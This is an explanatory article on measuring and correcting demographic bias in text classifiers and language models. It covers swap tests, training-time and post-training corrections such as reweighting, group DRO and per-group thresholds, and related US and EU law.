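Changing the dialect moved the word probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as a meaningless swap, such as "likes red" for "likes blue". This weakens Orji's claim in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) that any difference had to come from the dialect because the four versions mean the same. Some of the response may also be a reaction to unfamiliar text, since both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. Specific stereotypes are harder to dismiss, such as "foreign" for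 Pidgin speakers and "shady" for speakers of African American English. The study measured word probabilities, not decisions, so it has no flip rate.

### Names, templates and real sentences

Many names suggest an age or social class as well as a race. In the lists that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used, "Nancy" and "Betsy" suggest an older woman than "Courtney" does. Averaging over ten names reduces the influence of any single name, but not the influence of an age or class difference between whole lists. A tester can add control names, as the Chilean surname study did with rare surnames that lacked elite status. Stating the race removes the ambiguity, but few real applications do so, and Claude 2.0 reacted differently to stated attributes than to names.

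Some swaps change more than the group a sentence mentions. The clinical terms in the disability study included "depression" and "hearing loss", and one of the tools, VADER, scores text partly from a fixed list of words. VADER's drop of 0.25 for clinical terms may largely reflect the values it assigns to "depression" and "loss". Scoring a harmless sentence as negative is still a fault, but it isn't clear evidence that VADER scores disability itself as negative.

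Templates also differ from real writing. HateCheck's sentences average nine words, and filling one template with a hundred names does not give a hundred independent tests. Templates and real posts can rank models differently, as they did with the two versions of Toxic-BERT. One version had been trained on data from a Jigsaw competition about unintended bias. Common disability terms raised its toxicity scores less than the original version's in the real posts, but more in the templates.

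One reply is to edit natural text, as in the tests with biographies and social media posts. People can also make edits that should change the answer, which catches a classifier that passes every swap test by always giving the same answer. Wang and Song used 2,438 pairs of film reviews in which paid workers had edited one review as little as possible to reverse its sentiment. Their four models were right on 78% to 90% of the reviews edited from negative to positive, compared with 94% to 98% of the others. The models' reasons often mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm, so some of these edits may not have fully reversed the sentiment.

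If a test finds no bias, that result applies only to the details and wordings tested. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good HateCheck result shows that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general. Törnberg's models, for example, would have passed a test for prejudice against Black names even though they were biased against African American English.

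## Correcting the data and the training

When tests show a gap between groups, a developer can correct the pre-trained model before fine-tuning it, or change the examples, the loss or the internal representation during fine-tuning. Most of these methods shrink the gap they target but slightly reduce overall accuracy. They are less reliable for words and groups that the developer did not list, and some replace one kind of error with another.

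### De-biasing a model before fine-tuning

If one team could remove the bias from a pre-trained model, everybody who fine-tuned it later would benefit. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a penalty for relying on identity terms, replaced the classification layer with a new one, and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without the penalty. The loss in the first stage was

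usual loss + α × sum over identity terms of (change in the prediction when the term is removed)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, the first dataset came from the social network Gab and the second from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To measure bias, the team used template sentences and added up how far each identity term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. F1 is a measure of performance that combines precision with the true positive rate.

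| Training | Bias (lower is better) | F1 on Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 11.5 | 53.7 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 8.3 | 55.8 |
| Gab with the penalty, then Stormfront | 6.9 | 56.4 |
| Stormfront only, with the penalty | 3.8 | 51.5 |

De-biasing in the first stage reduced the bias from 11.5 to 6.9, but about 70% of that reduction also appeared without the penalty, so that part came from the extra training data. The rest is small compared with the variation between runs. Applying the penalty on Stormfront itself worked much better, but it lowered F1 by about two points.

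The method was also unstable when Jin and colleagues tried to correct several biases at once. When the first stage covered identity terms and dialect, the final Gab classifier had a bias of 21.3, slightly worse than the 20.0 of an untreated one. With a first stage that covered three biases, five of six runs produced an unusable model for resolving pronouns.

A more recent method changes a model's answers to questions about stereotypes. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, used questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If p₁ is the probability of the stereotypical answer and p₂ that of the other, their loss is

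λ₁ ln p₁ − λ₂ ln p₂ + λ₃ (p₁ − p₂)² + λ₄ × (change from the original model on neutral prompts)

The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other more likely. Because ln p₁ has no lower limit, these terms can push the probabilities too far. Without the squared term, a small Gemma model gave the stereotypical answer a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. With the squared term, the probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 0.81 to 0.45.

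Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to answer yes-or-no questions about income, employment and credit risk from records written out as text. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the gap in equalized odds between men and women fell from 0.270 to 0.248, and accuracy fell from 0.754 to 0.749. The gap shrank in eight of the nine cases, a significant result by the team's sign test (p = 0.019). But this test doesn't account for the size of each change, and it assumes that the nine cases are independent, although they share three models and three datasets. In the ninth case, Llama on credit risk, the gap grew from 0.130 to 0.240.

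These gains seem to conflict with the results of Steed and colleagues, who found that de-biasing RoBERTa hardly changed the pattern of bias in the finished classifier. Steed's team edited only the vectors for individual words and then retrained every layer, so the model could easily relearn the bias. Arzaghi's team changed all the weights, then fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves those weights fixed. Jin's team used a first task that closely resembled the second. Steed and colleagues consider their results compatible with Jin's, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier biases. No experiment has isolated which of these differences in method matters.

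In both positive studies, a correction on the final task did at least as well as de-biasing the model in advance, and for the Stormfront classifier it did clearly better. In Arzaghi's experiments, training on each record a second time with the gender switched reduced the average gap to 0.243. De-biasing a model in advance lets many developers reuse the result, but they still need to test the classifiers they build from it.

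### Adding and swapping examples

Of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay", 58% were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until comments containing such terms were toxic no more often than comments in general, balancing short and long comments separately. By the frequencies given earlier, about 370 toxic comments contained "gay". For these to make up only 9.6% of the comments with the word, there had to be 370/0.096, or about 3,850, such comments, some 3,200 more than in the original dataset. The word would then no longer raise the logit on its own.

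The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data in total, across all the terms. It assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5% of them. On template sentences, the summed differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised the sum to 77.7, so the benefit did not come just from having more data. AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

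Gaps between terms remained, and the method helps only with terms that somebody has listed. Dixon's networks were also much simpler than BERT. This kind of correction may work less well on a pre-trained model, since Steed's team found that balancing pronouns or deleting identity terms did little to reduce bias in RoBERTa. Adding harmless examples might work better than deletion, because it gives the model evidence against the association, but Steed's team did not test it.

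Counterfactual data augmentation creates the missing examples automatically by adding a copy of each example with the group swapped and the label unchanged. Suppose 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments contain "gay", while 10 toxic and 90 harmless ones contain "straight". After swapping in both directions, each word appears in 380 toxic and 360 harmless comments. The two words are now equally associated with toxicity, but 51% of the comments containing each are toxic, so both words count as evidence of toxicity.

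*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that augmentation lowered a toxicity classifier's score for "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.82 and raised its score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.11. The average difference in score between versions of a text that mention different identities fell only from 0.140 to 0.127 on real harmless comments, and it rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences.

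Swapping terms can also produce wrong labels. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes the insult, so the altered copy should not keep the label "toxic". A biography with its pronouns swapped may still contain other clues to gender.

Garg's team also tried replacing every listed identity term with the same placeholder, which guarantees equal scores for sentences that differ only in those terms. Both sentences then scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier treated them equally, but it now flagged both harmless sentences instead of one.

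### Reweighting a four-cell table

Reweighting leaves the texts unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 500 mention a group. Of these, 300 are toxic, compared with 700 of the other 9,500. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used the formula

w = N / (G × n)

where N is the number of examples, G the number of cells in the table and n the number of examples in the cell. For 300 examples, the weight is 10,000/(4 × 300) = 8.33. Another common formula compares the size a cell would have if group and label were unrelated with its actual size:

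w = (examples in the group × examples with the label) / (N × n)

| Cell | Comments | Weight, equal cells | Weighted total | Weight, group and label unrelated | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group, toxic | 300 | 8.33 | 2,500 | 0.17 | 50 |
| Mentions the group, harmless | 200 | 12.50 | 2,500 | 2.25 | 450 |
| No mention, toxic | 700 | 3.57 | 2,500 | 1.36 | 950 |
| No mention, harmless | 8,800 | 0.28 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 8,550 |

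Both sets of weights remove the association between group and toxicity in the training data. Weighting the cells equally also raises the share of toxic comments from 10% to 50%, so a classifier trained this way will tend to score every comment too high, by about ln 9, or 2.2, on the logit scale. The other weights keep the share at 10%.

Large weights may also cause the classifier to memorise a few comments instead of learning a general rule, because an example with a weight of 12.5 affects training as much as 12.5 ordinary ones. Surana capped the weights at 50 for this reason.

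### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can leave a small group with a high error rate. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava measured an accuracy of only 59.0% in BERT's worst group. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worse, correctly classifying only 44.0% of harmless comments about Black people and flagging the rest.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

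minimise over the model's weights: max over groups g of L_g

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and a "group" is usually a combination of identity and label. In practice, training gives each group a weight q_g and updates it after every batch:

q_g ← q_g × e^(η L_g)

The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains on the weighted sum of the losses. With η = 0.001, Surana's setting, the weight of a group with a loss of 1.0 grows by a factor of e^0.0008 per step relative to the weight of a group with a loss of 0.2. If the losses stayed the same, its relative weight would be 2.2 times as large after 1,000 steps.

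Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from the same source as CivilComments, using ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO. The table shows the results for comments that mention white people, the identity with the largest gap in error rates under ordinary training. Calibration error is the average distance between the scores and the actual share of toxic comments.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
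|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC (low values warn of false positives) | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC (low values warn of missed toxicity) | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Harmless comments scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Calibration error, comments with no identity | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional calibration error, comments about white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |

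Both corrections made harmless comments about white people less likely to outrank toxic comments from the rest of the data. They also made toxic comments about white people more likely to rank below harmless comments from the rest of the data. The classifiers did not get better at separating toxic from harmless comments within each identity, so the corrections mostly lowered the scores of comments about white people relative to other comments.

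More worryingly, both corrections gave about one in ten harmless comments about white people a score above 0.9, even though reweighting lowered the average score of all such comments from 0.214 to 0.129. A website that automatically deleted comments scoring above 0.9 would have deleted more of these harmless comments after the correction than before. The test set contained only 276 comments about white people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same problem appeared for comments about Muslims and about gay people. A developer who looked only at the improved BPSN AUC would have missed it.

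Group DRO made calibration similar for all identities, but only by making it much worse for comments that mention no identity. Similar calibration is of little use if the scores are unreliable for every group.

### Penalising different answers to a pair

Counterfactual logit pairing builds the swap test into training. For each text x, the program creates a version x′ with different identity terms and adds a penalty if the logits differ:

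loss = sum of usual losses + λ × sum of |logit(x) − logit(x′)|

A larger λ makes the model treat the two versions more alike. Unlike augmentation, the penalty doesn't need a correct label for x′, but it still assumes that both versions should get the same answer.

In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, counterfactual logit pairing worked far better than augmentation. With λ = 5, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14. The average difference in score between versions of the same real, harmless comment fell from 0.140 to 0.002. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but comments with identity terms make up a small part of the test data, so overall AUC is a poor measure of the effect on them.

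The classifier became better at recognising the harmless comments among those and worse at recognising the toxic ones. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that the specific group mentioned contributed to the toxicity of 27 of the 83 comments. The average gap in true negative rates between identity terms fell from 0.084 to 0.041, while the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

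Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve this problem. The model had learned nearly identical vectors for all the identity terms, so it treated them alike in toxic comments too.

The correction also generalised poorly to new words. Garg's team trained with 35 identity terms and kept others for testing. For the held-out terms, the average difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A developer therefore needs a long list of terms and should test on terms outside it.

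### Training in two stages

Group DRO and reweighting require labels showing which groups each training text mentions. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers label their collection of comments, but most datasets have no such labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the classifier's mistakes instead. A first model trains briefly, then a second model trains from scratch with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists default settings of half the usual number of steps for the first model and a weight of 10.

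A model that relies on a shortcut fails on the examples that contradict it, so its mistakes can reveal the shortcut. Suppose the first model wrongly flags 200 of the 270 harmless comments containing "gay" and misses 20 of the 370 toxic ones. If each mistake has a weight of 10 and every other comment a weight of 1, the harmless comments count as 200 × 10 + 70 = 2,070 and the toxic ones as 20 × 10 + 350 = 550. The weighted share of toxic comments among those with the word falls from 58% to 21%, without anyone having to identify the word as a shortcut.

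But a correct prediction also counts as an error when the label is wrong. If annotators labelled harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and a model correctly classified some of them as harmless, training would push ten times as hard to change those predictions to offensive.

In last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, the developer takes a normally fine-tuned classifier, freezes everything except the classification layer, and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and label. In BERT's two-class design, this changes only 1,536 weights. It can work because a biased classifier often already has features for recognising insults but gives too much weight to the identity terms.

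Last-layer retraining normally requires group labels for the balanced data, but Ravuru and Srivastava replaced them with surface patterns their program had discovered. For each pattern, they took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it. On CivilComments, this matched the worst-group accuracy of 70.1% previously reported for last-layer retraining with human group labels. Retraining did not help when they used patterns that a sentiment classifier did not rely on.

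A weaker link between identity and toxicity may not be the main reason for the substantial improvement from 59.0% to about 70%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that the main imbalance in CivilComments is that toxic comments are rare in all groups. Merely giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight could therefore raise worst-group accuracy. A swap test before and after the correction would show more directly whether the classifier relies less on identity terms.

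The same study added random label errors at several rates. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments varied from 69.0% to 50.1%, while AFR's stayed between 63.3% and 66.2%. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the original classifier predicted poorly, and uses group labels only to choose its settings. The label errors were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method works when annotators consistently misjudge one group.

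A developer can also fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group's examples and merge the copies. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_g for those after training on group g, the merged model has the weights

θ₀ + λ × sum over groups of (θ_g − θ₀)

*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) tested this with DistilBERT on the same collection of comments. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, merging cut the gap in equalized odds by about 34% to 47% for gender and 58% to 73% for race. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Merging also cut the gap in demographic parity by 41% to 58%, though this measure is less informative for toxic comments.

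### Removing a group from the representation

If BERT's summary of a text, h, encodes gender along some direction v, a program can subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

where v has a length of 1. In an example with only two numbers, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and v is 0, so a classifier can no longer read anything from that direction.

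Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a model can encode gender in several ways. Repeated projection trains a linear classifier to predict gender from h, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another on what remains. The process stops when the predictions are no better than chance. Each round also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the correction in one step. It changes the representations as little as possible on average while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to predict the group better than a constant guess. For two groups, this requires only that their average representations be the same.

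This guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. For example, a feature might always be 0 for one group, but +1 for half of the other group and −1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the feature unchanged, but a network that squares the feature can separate the groups perfectly. Removal is therefore safest just before a linear classification layer, with the rest of the model frozen.

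Further training can restore the information even after it has been completely removed. If gender helps to predict the label in the fine-tuning data, gradient descent will adjust the weights to recover it from any remaining clues in the text. This probably explains why subtracting biased directions from RoBERTa's word vectors had so little effect in experiments by Steed's team.

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) cites proxies in the text as a reason to edit the representation instead. But removing gender from the representation may also remove correlated evidence about the job. LEACE lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points when Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

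Adversarial training is meant to keep the model from encoding the group. A second classifier learns to predict the group from h, while the main model learns to do its task and make the second classifier fail. When Jin and colleagues tried this with identity terms, the resulting hate speech classifiers were unusable. When they tried it with dialect, the main model accepted 77.5% of a large set of tweets in African American English, compared with 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues assumed that all of these tweets were harmless.

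### Fine-tuned language models and older methods

For tabular data, a developer could use a conventional classifier, such as logistic regression, instead of a language model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026) compared the two on six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, covering income, reoffending and credit default. It tested eight established bias corrections on conventional classifiers. It also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without first correcting the data.

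Fine-tuned models had a smaller average gap in 11 of 18 fairness comparisons, but the difference was never statistically significant. They performed significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of accuracy and related measures. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took 1.1 hours per task and method.

In the income predictions, the methods can reduce accuracy while making results more equal between men and women. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

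| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in share of "yes" answers | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no correction | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Conventional with MAAT | 0.844 | 0.730 | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no correction | 0.871 | 0.794 | 0.168 | 0.055 |
| GPT-4o-mini with FairMask | 0.867 | 0.777 | 0.133 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LTDD | 0.787 | 0.574 | 0.017 | 0.069 |

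MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness. FairMask adjusts the protected attribute before classification, and for GPT-4o-mini it nearly eliminated the gap in true positive rates with almost no loss of performance. LTDD removes the parts of other features that are associated with the protected attribute. It produced by far the smallest gap in "yes" answers, but it widened the gap in true positive rates and left the classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.574, only slightly better than giving everybody the same answer.

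The average figures hide this problem. For GPT-4o-mini, correcting the data reduced the gap in "yes" answers by 40.9% on average and accuracy by only 2.1%, which makes the loss of accuracy look small for every method. In the same study, test sets with equal numbers from each group and label also made prompted models look fairer. Their average gap in "yes" answers was more than twice as large on data with the natural proportions.

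These results may not apply to free text. In a table, the protected attribute has its own column, so a program can easily adjust it. In a comment or a biography, it may be spread over many words. The comparison does show that a developer with tabular data has little reason to choose a language model for the sake of fairness.

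## Correcting scores and decisions after training

Many organisations cannot retrain the classifier they use, because they buy it as a service or lack the original data. They can still change how they use its output by setting a separate threshold for each group, converting the scores into more accurate probabilities, correcting a general bias towards one answer, or sending uncertain cases to a person.

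### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equal opportunity or equalized odds by adjusting a trained classifier. Their method needs each case's score and group, and data on how scores relate to the true answers in each group, but not the text or the model's weights.

In the earlier toxicity example, a threshold of 1.645 flagged 5% of one group's harmless comments (average logit 0) and 8.9% of the other's (average logit 0.3). Suppose that toxic comments in both groups average 2.5, with the same standard deviation of 1. Raising only the second group's threshold by 0.3 then has these effects:

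| Comments that mention the second group | Threshold 1.645 | Threshold 1.945 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Toxic comments caught | 80.4% | 71.1% |

If 900 of 1,000 comments about the second group are harmless, the corrected filter wrongly flags about 35 fewer harmless comments and misses about 9 more toxic ones. This helps people who write harmless comments about that group but hurts the targets of toxic comments, many of whom probably belong to the group that the correction was supposed to help. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

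The new threshold equalises the false positive rates but makes the true positive rates differ. At 1.645, the filter caught 80% of toxic comments in both groups, and only the false positive rates differed. No useful pair of fixed thresholds equalises both rates, because the filter separates toxic from harmless comments better in the first group, where their average scores are 2.5 apart, than in the second, where they are 2.2 apart.

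Hardt and colleagues get around this by making some decisions at random. For example, the filter could lower the first group's threshold to 1.57 but let through a random 14% of the comments above it. It would then flag 5% of harmless comments and catch 71% of toxic ones in both groups. This makes the rates equal by missing more toxic comments about the first group, without improving results for the second.

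The method also works when a service returns only "yes" or "no", but less well. To bring the second group's false positive rate down to 5%, the operator would have to overturn 44% of the "yes" answers at random. The filter would then catch only 45% of the toxic comments about that group, compared with 71% when the operator can see the scores.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate the cost of such corrections, with race as the group. They assumed that lending was profitable when a borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. Profit was highest when the lender set a separate threshold for each race with no fairness requirement.

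| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the same threshold applied to everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the cost of correcting this, because the lender can invest in better predictions and the applicant cannot. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when it is no longer possible to get better data and features.

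Group thresholds require knowing the group in every case. A program can search a comment for an identity term, but it can only estimate a writer's dialect. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies the method under such uncertainty. In the toxicity example, suppose a program recognises 80% of the second group's comments and its mistakes are unrelated to the scores. The group's false positive rate then falls to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 8.9% = 5.8%, not to 5%.

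### Fitting scores to outcomes

Recalibration changes the scores so that they match how often the true answer is "yes". A common method takes labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training and fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

new logit = a × old logit + b

The number b corrects a general lean towards one answer, and a corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious.

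Recalibrating all comments with a single formula can leave the scores for one group badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 comments score 0.8, and 100 of them mention a certain group. Of those 100, 34 are toxic, compared with 666 of the other 900. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.70, which is right on average but about twice the true rate for comments that mention the group. If a is positive, recalibration also keeps all comments in the same order, so adjusting the threshold to match would produce the same decisions as before.

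Fitting the formula separately for each group would give scores of 0.34 and 0.74. Applying one threshold to these new scores has the same effect as applying separate thresholds to the old ones. Separate fitting makes the scores more accurate but can widen the gap in false positives. In the toxicity example, suppose 10% of comments about the first group and 30% of comments about the second are toxic. A comment then has a 23% chance of being toxic at a logit of 1.645 if it is about the first group, and at 1.24 if it is about the second. A filter that flags every comment with at least a 23% chance would flag 5% of harmless comments about the first group and 17.5% of those about the second, up from 8.9%.

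Calibration within groups also does not make "yes" answers equally reliable across groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proved that, for some calibrated scores, no shared threshold makes them equally reliable, except in special cases. For example, if one group's flagged comments all score 0.9 and another's all score 0.6, then 90% of the flags are right in the first group and 60% in the second.

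Recalibration also fits the scores to any mistakes in the labels.

### Subtracting a lean towards "yes" or "no"

Developers can estimate a generative model's lean toward one answer without any labels. Contextual calibration, the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), asks the model the usual question about inputs that have no content. It averages each answer's probability over three such inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. A model with no lean would give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities. For a real input, the method divides each answer's probability by that answer's average and rescales the results to add up to 1.

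Suppose the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.7 on the empty inputs. The correction then subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, from the logit of every answer. Two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name might score 0.75 and 0.65 before the correction, and 0.56 and 0.44 after it. The correction removes the general lean towards "yes" but leaves the difference between the names, because both logits fall by the same amount and stay 0.48 apart. At a threshold of 0.5, both applicants would have succeeded before the correction, but the second now fails.

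A developer could instead measure the model's lean toward one label separately for each group, using an input that contains only the group's name. Subtracting a different amount for each group would have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group, with the same trade-offs.

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists three causes of a model's bias toward one answer when the prompt contains worked examples. The model may favour the most common answer among the examples, the answer in the last example, or particular words. The bias therefore changes with the prompt, and developers need to measure it again after each edit.

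An input such as "N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts, which also captures any lean caused by the vocabulary. But *Batch Calibration* found that this failed on the question task too, and proposed estimating the lean from a batch of real inputs. If most of those inputs are harmless, however, a low average score is partly correct, and cancelling all of it would create false positives.

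*Beyond Performance* (2024) compares such corrections with fine-tuning on a few labelled examples, which can teach a model how common each answer is in the task. Only developers who can change the model can use fine-tuning.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A classifier can also abstain, leaving a case undecided. The operator sets two thresholds instead of one and sends the cases between them to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, and the selective error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Widening the gap between the thresholds usually lowers both.

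In the toxicity example, suppose the filter passes comments with a logit below 0.5, flags those above 2 and sends the rest to a person. The results for harmless comments are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 28.6% | 37.6% |
| Coverage | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| Flagged automatically | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Error rate among automatic decisions | 3.2% | 7.1% |

Both groups have fewer automatic errors than with the single threshold, which wrongly flagged 5% of the first group's harmless comments and 8.9% of the second's. But the second group's error rate is now 2.2 times the first group's, up from 1.8 times, and more of its harmless comments wait for a reviewer.

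*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even as average accuracy improves, so an operator who watches only the average would miss the problem. The result depends on how far each group's right and wrong answers lie from the threshold. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier gives 60 harmless comments about a group a score of 0.45 and another 40 a score of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies the 60 correctly and wrongly flags the 40. If people decide every case between 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the classifier decides only the 40, and its accuracy on this group falls from 60% to zero.

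This could easily happen after some corrections during training. Surana's reweighting, for instance, pushed more harmless comments about some groups above 0.9, where they would fall outside a middle band of scores sent to a reviewer. The 2020 study found that abstention can work well when the classifier is already equally accurate for all groups, so it is a poor substitute for reducing the accuracy gap.

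The same study covered only the accuracy of the automatic decisions, not what reviewers did with the rest. If reviewers see the score and usually agree with it, reviewing the middle band will change few decisions. Reviewers may also share the classifier's bias, and their decisions probably depend on what they know about the writer, as the annotators' did in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. An operator can test whether reviewers follow the model by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing decisions made with and without it.

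### Legal limits

US law forbids group-specific thresholds in much of hiring. A rule that Congress added in 1991, printed in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This wording would also cover recalibration by group. The section does not mention software, but a classifier that scores job applicants could plausibly count as such a test, though a website's toxicity filter would not.

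The same section also restricts employers who leave a gap uncorrected. A practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can also be liable for refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. Replacing the classifier for all applicants therefore looks safer than adjusting some applicants' scores.

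The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to measure bias in automated tools that substantially help them choose whom to hire or promote, but it does not require them to correct that bias. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers need an independent audit every year and must publish a summary with selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

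The law does not require employers to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws may. The auditor is not allowed to use software to guess applicants' race or sex. Several employers can pool their data even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, so an audit can miss a gap that cancels out in the total, as in the warehouse and finance example. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

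The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

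A new article in the regulation also allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias. It does not specify whether a separate threshold for each group is lawful.

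The disability organisation EDF (2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data instead of placing stronger duties on developers. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary. The final text includes that condition.

### Is a correction by group unequal treatment?

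The argument over adjusting scores by group is older than language models. Before 1991, some US employment tests used within-group scoring, which ranks people only against members of their own group. *Issues in Equity and Law*, published by the US National Academies, describes how the Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed about whether this was legal and fair.

Opponents of adjusting scores by group hold that people with the same score should get the same decision. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, argued that valid and unbiased tests will often select groups at different rates when the groups differ in job-related skills. On this view, adjusting the scores gives a preference by race rather than repairing the test. Gottfredson also described employers as in a legal bind, because they can often avoid unequal results only by unlawfully treating people unequally.

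Supporters reply that the same score may not mean the same thing for everyone. If a classifier overlooks qualified members of one group more often, a single threshold makes them bear the consequences of the classifier's errors. Hardt and colleagues think the decision maker should bear those consequences instead.

The effect of equalising error rates depends on why the scores differ between groups, which cannot be determined from error rates alone. Hardt and colleagues showed this by constructing two cases. In one, the score uses race or a stand-in for it, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses only a relevant factor, such as income, that happens to differ between races. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes had exactly the same statistical relationship in both cases. Equalising the error rates removes the use of race in the first case but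 introduces it in the second, which they call "corrective discrimination".

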